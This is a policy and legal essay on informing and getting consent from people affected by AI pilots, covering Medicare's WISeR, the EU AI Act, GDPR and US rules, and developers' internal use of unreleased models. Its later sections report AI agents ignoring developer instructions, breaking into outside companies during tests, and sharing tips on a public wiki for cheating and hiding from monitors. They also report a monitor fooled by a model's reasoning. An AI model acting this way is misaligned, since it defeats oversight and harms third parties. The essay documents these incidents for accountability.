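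Under WISeR, patients can appeal only after Medicare rejects a bill, though CMS often repeats that they keep all their appeal rights. If a company refuses a treatment in advance, the patient must find a doctor willing to go ahead, have the treatment, and risk having to pay for it before an appeal can start. People who can't afford that risk never get to appeal. The company loses its payment only if an appeal succeeds, so it is least likely to lose payment when it wrongly refuses poor patients. CMS could fix this by letting patients appeal these refusals to someone outside the company before they have the treatment.

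CMS could easily publish results, because it already requires the companies to report how many requests they approve and refuse, how long they take, and how often they reverse their decisions. If it published these figures every month, a doctor in Washington who knew that Virtix was refusing most requests might be more willing to try again. In its March complaint, EFF (2026) argued that the public lacked the information to judge whether the program's safeguards were adequate. Democrats in Congress were still asking for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

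An end date keeps a pilot from becoming permanent without anyone deciding that it should. WISeR is due to end on December 31, 2031. That is a long time for an 83-year-old to wait, and CMS has reserved the right to add regions and treatments before then. EFF found that a planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A pilot this long also needs earlier limits. For example, CMS could automatically approve any request that a company doesn't answer in time. The company would then have a strong reason to answer, since it earns nothing from approvals.

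When individuals can't leave a pilot, their elected representatives can still end it. The GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect, which would have given legislators an early chance to reject it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had voted in June to cut off WISeR's funding, but that bill stalled, and the temporary spending law Congress passed instead expires on December 11. Legislators can use this power well only if they know how the pilot is going, which is another reason to publish the results.

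### Does everyone have to be included?

Officials can make a serious case against letting people opt out. A clinic that bills Medicare for useless skin grafts would advise all its patients to decline the review, so its fraudulent claims would go unreviewed while honest doctors still had to do the paperwork. Opt-outs would also make the evaluation less reliable, because the remaining cases would no longer resemble Medicare as a whole. Officials can also argue that a public program should apply the same rules to everyone.

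The point about fraud is convincing. Patients can't have a right to exempt their doctors' bills from checks, just as a wanted person can't have a right to stop the police from looking for them. Equal treatment is a weaker argument here, because WISeR already treats people unequally. Curry needs approval for his injection, while a farmer across the border in Kansas with the same insurance and bad back does not. CMS chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others. This inequality may be justified as a way to learn whether the pilot works, but officials who accept it can't also claim that equality rules out every exception.

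CMS could keep the approval requirement for all patients but let those who object to AI have a clinician review their request without the software. A dishonest clinic would gain little from this, because the clinician would still examine its records. As with any opt-out, patients who choose it shouldn't have to wait longer.

A few such choices would hardly affect the evaluation if researchers kept comparing whole states. Suppose the AI review reduces injections by 15 percent, and 3 percent of patients choose a human reader, the same share as declined the trial in Nairobi. Even if the human readers approved everything, injections across the state would still fall by about 14.6 percent, as long as those patients were otherwise typical. If a third of patients chose a human reader, the comparison would be less useful, but CMS would have learned that many of the people it insures don't trust the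 system.

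## What does the law require?

Patients in the six Medicare pilot states have no legal right to refuse the AI review. People in the European Union can refuse to take part in some AI tests, because the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to get informed consent before trying certain systems on the public. This rule covers far fewer live trials than it first appears to. Most other duties to notify people apply whenever an organization uses AI or personal data, whether or not it is running a trial.

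### Consent under the EU's AI Act

Articles 60 and 61 of the Act govern "testing in real-world conditions." *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. The clearest example is a first pilot of a new system.

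The system must also be high-risk. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including software that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for benefits. If Ruth Adler had applied for her disability benefit in Spain, the recommender that reads her file would be high-risk. The rules apply to tests that the developer (the "provider" in the Act) runs before putting the system on the market or into service.

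The provider must first get each subject's freely given consent. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, another law firm's copy of the text, it must explain beforehand:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse, or to leave at any time, without giving a reason or losing anything
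- how to have the system's recommendation or decision reversed or disregarded
- the test's EU-wide identification number and whom to contact.

The provider must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. Anyone who withdraws can ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently, though withdrawing doesn't undo what the provider has already done.

These terms are stricter than the American rules for low-risk research, because Article 61 has no waiver for tests in which asking everyone would be impracticable. Women in the Swedish breast screening trial got a notice and could opt out, but they didn't sign anything. A company that wanted to repeat the trial with software not yet on the market would apparently need about 100,000 documented consents. Collecting them would be expensive and would probably protect few women better than the notice did. The rule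 would help Adler more. She must be able to refuse without losing anything, so the agency would have to let a caseworker decide her claim without the system.

This assumes that Adler is a subject of the test. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, and a vendor might argue that only the caseworker participates. But a provider must tell subjects how to get the system's output reversed and protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Both duties make much more sense for a claimant than for a caseworker, so the better reading includes Adler.

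### Approval, time limits and reversal

The provider also needs permission from a national regulator, called a market surveillance authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the provider must submit a plan for the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. EU legislators acknowledged in 2026 that countries had been slow to set up their AI authorities, so some tests may go ahead without a proper review of their plans. The Act doesn't replace ethics review where other laws require it.

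Next, the provider registers the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* lists the required details, beginning with the identification number and the provider's contact details. Under Article 71, only the authorities and the European Commission can read the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public. A Spanish disability organization might therefore learn about a test of the recommender only from a claimant who had been asked to join.

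A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning. The provider must report any serious incident. It must also fix the problem at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The provider is liable for any damage under existing law, but the Act creates no special compensation fund.

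Finally, it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's output. An agency can reopen a refused claim and pay the arrears, but that may come too late for someone who has lost their home. Nobody can reverse an operation, so a provider could satisfy this condition only by ensuring that doctors could disregard the output before operating.

### When police can test without asking

Law enforcement bodies can test a system without the subjects' consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

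In the London trials of facial recognition, officers stopped 14 people whom the software had wrongly matched. A police force in the EU that did the same would affect those people negatively, so it would fail the first condition and could not rely on the exception. In practice, the police can safely use the exception only for a shadow deployment, in which officers on the street never see the matches. The Act separately bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, and Article 60 doesn't lift that ban.

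Tests in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public section of the database. The exception to consent covers only law enforcement. An immigration office that tests software on asylum claims may keep the registration non-public, but it must still ask the applicants for consent.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had changed the Act in three relevant ways.

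It extended Article 60 beyond the Annex III list to products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. Any separate rules on testing those products still apply.

It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in a second group of products, such as aircraft, machinery and cars. National rules for these tests must include the consent requirement but not the requirement that outputs be reversible, presumably because some outputs, such as landing a plane, can't be reversed. A carmaker can't get written consent from every pedestrian, so courts will probably have to distinguish a bystander from someone like Adler, whose own case the system processes.

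Third, and most importantly, the Omnibus postponed most requirements for high-risk systems in ordinary use, to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One of the postponed rules, Article 26, will require organizations to tell people when a high-risk system on the Annex III list makes or assists a decision about them. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

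The delay of the AI Act's checks until December 2027 does not apply to Articles 60 and 61, but it removes much of the incentive to use them. A system normally has to pass those checks before anyone puts it into service, and the two articles let a provider test it on real people first if the provider gets their consent and meets other conditions. Until December 2027, a benefits recommender has no such checks to pass. Its vendor can supply it to a Spanish agency for a three-month pilot, call this putting it into service, and ask no claimant for consent. The Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, which describes the pilot quite well, though a regulator might still argue that the pilot is a test.

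The gap could last longer for systems that agencies install soon. A high-risk system already in service when the requirements begin will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For almost three years after the new deadline, claimants could therefore be subject to a system that never passed the checks and that they never agreed to test.

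The arrangement will be easier to defend once the Act's requirements apply. Michelle Meyer criticized the "A/B illusion", in which people demand consent for a test but not for a rollout of the same untested idea. Under the full Act, a provider will have to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before rolling it out, or get consent to test it.

### Trials outside Articles 60 and 61

The A/B test that helped OpenAI approve the flattering version of GPT-4o would fall outside these articles even today, because ChatGPT was already on the market and a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it for advice. Article 50 does apply. Since August 2026, it has required companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with a chatbot, according to Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline*. This duty applies whether or not a company is running a trial. People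 in a ChatGPT test group already know that ChatGPT is an AI, and the rule doesn't require OpenAI to tell them that they are getting a different model from other users.

Some software in public offices also falls outside these rules because it isn't high-risk. An EU system like the one that sorted letters for Britain's benefits department might be an example, if it only sorted the mail and did not assess anyone's entitlement. The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which leaves such university projects to research ethics rules.

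Article 60 covers testing only before a system reaches the market or goes into service. After that, the vendor can assign Adler's claim at random to one of two approved versions without asking her. A new version may need a fresh assessment if it makes a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Article 60 might then apply to a test of that version, but the vendor is the first to judge how big the change is.

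### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many of the trials that the AI Act leaves out. It applies whenever an organization handles personal data, in a shadow deployment as well as a pilot. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties in place, so a provider may need consent to a test under Article 61 and separate consent to the use of personal data.

Organizations must tell people why they are using their data, on what legal basis, who receives it and how long they will keep it. They must normally do this even if they got the data from somebody else, though there is an exception when informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, especially in research. An organization that relies on this exception must protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. An agency that can write to every claimant would struggle to justify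 using the exception.

If the organization later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell people before it starts. It also needs a legal basis for the new purpose or a good argument that the purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends partly on what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect them. Adler gave the agency her medical notes so it could decide her claim, and testing a vendor's software is arguably a different purpose. The Royal Free hospitals lost a similar argument under an older British law after they gave DeepMind patient records to test an app. But the GDPR generally treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes with proper safeguards, so an agency that works with university researchers may find compatibility easier to show.

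The weakness of these duties is that a company can try to meet them with a sentence in a privacy policy. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor wording, because it doesn't explain what the services are or how the data will help. By that standard, the chatbot companies' general statements about improving their services are poor notice of a live trial. Regulators can demand clearer wording, and companies could easily write a line such as "we sometimes answer your questions with a model we haven't released."

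The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can still argue their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

This right may cover Adler even though a caseworker signs off on every claim. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A recommender that caseworkers almost always follow could count in the same way. The organizers of a pilot often don't know how closely staff will follow the system until the pilot has run, so it would be prudent to offer human review from the first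 day.

### Pilots in American federal agencies

The United States has no general law like the GDPR or the AI Act. The main rules on AI pilots at federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that oversees those agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide federal benefits or to allocate care under public insurance is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

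Pilots are exempt from these practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, which would be hard to claim for a six-year program such as WISeR. The agency's chief AI officer must certify the pilot and keep a central record. The agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable. And "when possible," people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.

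The last condition is the closest thing to a consent rule for American government pilots, but it may not cover the people with most at stake. If Adler had applied for a federal benefit, only her caseworker would have interacted with the recommender. OMB seems to use different words when it means people in her position, since its rule on appeals protects "individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions." An agency could therefore give its staff a choice, tell claimants nothing, and argue that it had met the condition. It could also cite the words "when possible" in its defense.

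An agency could still read the condition broadly and treat an applicant as someone who interacts with the system through her file. That reading would suit the purpose of the exemption, since an agency that skips an impact assessment because its trial is small should at least tell the people who bear the risk. OMB's previous memorandum, from 2024, had a clearer rule that required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21, which replaced it in 2025, has no such requirement for pilots or for ordinary use.

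Agencies must still give some public notice. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to list pilots in their inventories of AI uses, along with planned, deployed and retired systems. They must update the inventories at least once a year and post a public version. A three-month pilot could begin and end between two updates, so the public might hear of it only afterwards. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory requirement.

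The memorandum does not help Adler as long as a state agency provides her benefit. Even someone claiming a federal benefit could not normally sue an agency just for ignoring the memorandum, because it is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to others.

### Deception and disclosure laws in the United States

American consumer protection law applies to a company's trial only if something about the trial is deceptive or unfair. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It can also act against a practice that causes substantial injury people can't reasonably avoid, if the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

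OkCupid's false match scores would be fairly easy to challenge as deceptive, since the company told users something untrue about the thing they came for. It is harder to challenge a company for saying nothing. After Facebook's emotion experiment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC that Facebook had deceived its users, partly because its data policy at the time had not mentioned research. The complaint did not lead to a public FTC case over the experiment. A company that secretly changes the model behind a chatbot might face more legal risk if customers had paid for a particular model by name, whereas few users of a free chatbot could point to a promise that the company broke.

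Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states let them sue under similar laws. Neither kind of law helps much against a state benefits office, because it isn't selling anything.

Several states have passed AI disclosure laws, nearly all of which cover AI use in general. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed need no label. This law would not apply to a tool like Penda's AI Consult, because it advises the clinician and sends the patient nothing. The tool could fall under a Texas law, in force since September 2025, that requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A silent trial probably falls outside both laws.

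Illinois employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment and promotion. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyze recorded video interviews have had to give applicants an explanation and get their consent. This protection is unusually strong and applies whether the software is new or well established.

California's privacy regulator has gone further for other important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice, and often an opt-out, before using technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in these decisions. An equivalent rule in Adler's state wouldn't help her, because a caseworker makes the final decision and the agency isn't a business. Colorado's broad 2024 law on consequential decisions would have required notice and a chance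 to appeal even when a system was only a substantial factor in the decision. Legislators postponed the law under pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is a better guide to what such laws attempt than to anyone's current rights.

Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who conducts research on people there to follow the Common Rule, the federal rules for research on human subjects, even without federal money. In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law. On their reading, the law would close the largest gap in the Common Rule, which ordinarily doesn't cover privately funded experiments. But a company could still answer that it was only testing its own product, not doing research in the legal sense.

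### The rules compared

The table covers the main regimes as they stand in December 2026, with later starting dates where they matter.

| Regime | Trigger | Notice | Consent | Way out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | A real-world test of a high-risk system before it is on the market or in service | Detailed, to each subject | Yes, documented; exception for some police tests | Withdrawal at any time, without loss | Reversal of outputs, deletion of data, damages under existing law |
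| EU AI Act, ordinary use | Any use of a chatbot; from December 2027, decisions involving Annex III systems | That AI is in use, not that it is on trial | No | None | Complaint to a regulator |
| GDPR | Any use of personal data, including in a silent trial | Purposes, recipients and any new purpose | Only if the organization relies on it as its legal basis | Sometimes a right to object; limits on fully automated decisions | Complaint to a regulator, court action, compensation |
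| M-25-21 | A federal pilot that claims exemption from the rules for high-impact AI | When possible, to people who may interact with the AI | Opt-in when possible | Opt-out when possible | Human review and appeal where practicable |
| US consumer protection law | A deceptive or unfair business practice | Only what is needed to avoid misleading people | No | None | FTC action; private lawsuits in many states |
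| State AI disclosure laws | Usually any use of AI in a listed field | That AI is in use, with details varying by state | Rarely, as for video interviews in Illinois | Occasionally, as in California from 2027 | Mostly enforcement by state authorities |

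## Who should be told when a lab uses an unreleased model itself?

Most laws on live trials apply only once a company offers an AI system to someone else. Developers often start using their own models internally months earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. By then its staff were already using the model for programming, sales, customer support and content moderation, so some customers may have dealt with GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it.

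### What unreleased models do inside a company

GPT-4 mostly wrote text for employees to check, but newer models work as agents. When an engineer asks one to fix a fault or run an experiment, it may spend hours reading files, writing code and running it on the company's computers. A mistake can do damage before anyone has looked at the work. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several examples. In one, a group of agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own working notes to ignore its developers' messages.

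Developers disclose some of this in system cards and risk reports. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which went to selected organizations in April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behavior before letting its staff use it widely. In an August risk report, the company said it looks for sabotage and recklessness by having one AI model read records of what other models have done and a filter check whatever that model flags. In September, Anthropic tested this monitor on the record of a model that had attacked outside systems. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has such a monitor and that it can fail badly.

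OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Companies write system cards for models they release, but some powerful models are never released. OpenAI has described an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has described one about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. The public learned about both because the models had broken into other organizations' systems.

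### Staff, customers, outsiders and the public

Employees are the easiest people to tell, and they may be the first to notice a problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw agents in late May leaving each other messages on a company server and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on that server in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. They had the server rebuilt and the tests resumed, and within days the agents had entered another company's systems. Staff need to know which unreleased models are running, what those models can reach, and whom to warn.

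Employees also need to be able to speak up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lets them report safety risks anonymously and forbids retaliation. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about an incident. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Customers have a claim to be told when an unreleased model handles their data or could disrupt a service they depend on. OpenAI uses internal models to read stored ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and find places where a user's mood worsened and the chatbot may have been at fault. This is a good use of the data, but users should be able to read about it, and about the replay of their old conversations, next to the setting.

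Customers have a stronger case for being told when an unreleased model reads their case files than when it only works on the vendor's code. The agency handling Ruth Adler's disability claim needs the vendor to test its code, but it hardly needs a letter each time the model rewrites some of it, since vendors don't say which engineer wrote which line either. But if an engineer gives the model a bug report with Adler's medical notes attached, the agency should have known from its contract that this could happen, and should have been able to forbid it.

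People outside the company who aren't its customers have no contract with it and no reason to expect anything. The company has nothing specific to tell them until a model reaches them. They may then need to know within hours, because they may be the only ones who can change a password or restore a file.

The public, by contrast, has an interest in finding out whether companies can control the models they are building. It needs enough detail to judge whether the rules are working, but it doesn't need to be told first or to know every model's name.

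### When the tests reached real companies

In 2026, several developers learned that their models had entered outsiders' systems during security tests. Such a test is similar to internal deployment, because in both cases a developer runs a powerful model before the public can use it, but in a test the model is doing an exercise rather than the company's work. The developer also usually switches off some safeguards during a security test to see what the model can do. Nobody outside was supposed to be involved. In Anthropic's tests, the model had to break into an invented company and was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

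Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for an invented one with a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside computers, one of which gave it a way into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization and stopped when it identified its target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

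Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for the first three incidents. The company began searching its records on July 23, found the incidents on July 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. It reached only two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6, which the company found only in August.

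In OpenAI's most serious case, the victim noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without knowing that its own models were responsible. It made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) later found that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the owners of such services.

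Google's three incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, had notified the relevant developers by late July. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Its model stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says the model reportedly took no information.

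The table shows what the developers and testers have made public about the timing.

| Whose test, and who was affected | When it happened | When those affected were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face and account holders on other services | July | Hugging Face on July 20 or 21, after it had caught the intrusion itself; others later | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
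| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic: outside parties in a fourth incident | January | After its discovery in August | September |
| Meta: one outside service | No date given | No date given | Early August |
| Google: three companies | May | No date given | September 18 |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing Anthropic and OpenAI models: people and organizations online | July | No date given | August 4 |

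Google told the public about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. It says it contacted the affected companies, and if it did so at once, the delay in telling the public matters much less. Meta promised a report when it announced its incident. Both companies should publish the date they told the people affected, because the delay in telling them is the one that could have harmed them.

The British case differs from the others because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that in one case an agent invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. That person was in much the same position as the Reddit users whom the Zurich researchers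 deceived, except that no researcher had planned the deception. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

A company may not be the only party affected. The database that Opus 4.7 reached held several hundred rows of live data, some of it about users. Anthropic could notify the company, but only the company could tell its users, just as only the agency can tell Adler. A developer's notice therefore has to be detailed enough for the recipient to pass on.

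### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. The companies must also publish a report on each new model, but only when they make it available to others, so they don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally.

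The law is about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an internal model leaked Adler's file, the harm would fall far below that threshold. The duty to report particular incidents is also narrow, covering some deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer normally has 15 days to report to the state.

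New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, borrows much of California's approach and also addresses internal use. Labs must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events." Johnston is probably right about Anthropic's four incidents, since nobody was reported hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The laws come closer to covering what OpenAI's agents did. For about two months, the agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits and sharing tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether this materially raised the risk of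 a catastrophe, and it could argue that it did not.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code's categories cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly into either. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission anyway, though the Commission would not say when.

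The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But they must give the AI Office a full report only when they put the model on the market, and the public gets at most a summary. The Act's preamble also suggests that the Act's rules for these models don't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. That exemption might cover a research prototype, but arguably not a model that writes code for a product.

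Under the California and New York laws and the EU code, incident reports go to an authority. None of them requires the developer to contact the company whose systems its model entered. Data breach laws may require that company to warn its users, but it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Developers have good reasons to keep some facts about internal models secret. A competitor that knew what an unreleased model could do, or when its training had ended, could change its own plans. A description of a developer's best model would also interest spies. These reasons apply to a model's design and abilities, but hardly to the number of incidents in the past three months, the kinds of customer data that unreleased models can read, or the rules for using them. California already lets companies black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish,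 provided they explain in general terms what they have removed. The state's quarterly summaries could be made public on the same terms, after a delay of perhaps six months.

Security is a better reason for delay. OpenAI's models had found unknown flaws in other companies' software, and publishing the details before those companies could fix them would have helped criminals. That is a reason to tell the affected company first and the public afterwards. Under its new voluntary framework, OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will usually be the ones involving third parties, may take longer. That delay is acceptable only if OpenAI tells the third parties immediately.

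Another reason to wait is that early accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic said its incidents looked more like operational failures than alignment failures. In September it withdrew that judgment, because Mythos 5 in particular had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The company said its wish to disclose quickly had limited it. It could have avoided the error by publishing only the dates, systems and harm in July and explaining the cause later. If it had disclosed nothing until September, two organizations would have gone longer without learning of break-ins they had not detected.

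A public report can protect people its author has never heard of. The best evidence for public disclosure is that OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to begin its own search two days later, which is how these organizations came to be told. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organizations its models had entered might never have found out.

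OpenAI was much less open about the wiki, which it discussed publicly only after Reuters reported on it. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked about related internal incidents and called for mandatory independent audits. OpenAI itself has said voluntary commitments are not enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

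Voluntary reviews depend heavily on what the company allows. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, but limited them to roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach and a few days in its offices. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. These terms are much better, but Anthropic was still free to choose them. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups must weigh how hard to press a company against the risk of losing access to it.

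### Prevention, notice and repair

Nobody could have asked these companies for consent, because nobody expected to affect them. That is a good reason for the developers not having asked, but a weaker one for the British institute, which knew that its agents could reach the internet and could foresee that they might affect someone, though not whom. Since outsiders had no chance to protect themselves, the developer's duty to prevent harm has to be correspondingly strict. Many companies already invite hackers to attack their systems within agreed limits and pay them for the flaws they find. Testers who need real targets could start with companies that volunteer.

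Much of the work needed to prevent these incidents was ordinary. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the tests as they ran. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so in many cases a person or a monitoring program would have had time to step in. Developers can also give models an acceptable way to give up on a problem. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the test problems its agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident had never been solved by any of its models. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside firms that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and has built monitors that stop dangerous actions as they happen.

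When prevention fails and a model enters someone's systems, the developer should tell them as soon as it knows who they are, ideally within a day. The first message should say when the model got in, what it read, copied or changed, and whom to call. It can leave out the model's name and abilities, so trade secrecy is no reason to delay it. The developer also has to look for victims who haven't complained, because only it has the records. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic screened about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

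The developers have said least about repairing the harm. Anthropic offered to work with the affected organizations to fix the damage. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to a program for using OpenAI's models in cyberdefense. That access may be valuable, but it also supplies OpenAI's own product. Neither company mentioned compensation in its July account. If a model deletes a firm's records, the firm has to pay staff to restore them, and perhaps lawyers to work out which users it must warn. The moderators of the German wiki had to delete pages that the agents kept trying to replace.

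American courts generally make a company that blasts rock pay for the damage even if it was careful, partly because the neighbors gain nothing from the blasting and can do little to avoid it. Courts haven't settled whether the same rule covers tests of AI models, but the reasoning fits people who never knew about the test. Repair should also cover the data the model copied, which may remain in the developer's test records. Investigators need those records for a while, but the developer should remove personal details the investigation doesn't require and delete the rest when the investigation ends.

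## Does telling people spoil the trial or reduce trust?

The organizers of most live trials could tell people beforehand. Some choose not to because they think it would spoil the results, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Developers whose models broke into companies couldn't have warned those companies, because they didn't expect the break-ins.

Telling people about a trial might spoil it or reduce trust in three ways. People who know about the trial may behave differently. If they can refuse, the people who stay may differ from those who leave. And people may rate a good answer lower once they learn that an AI system wrote it. These problems can occur separately, and each needs a different remedy.

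### Do people act differently when they know?

Some of the best evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total.

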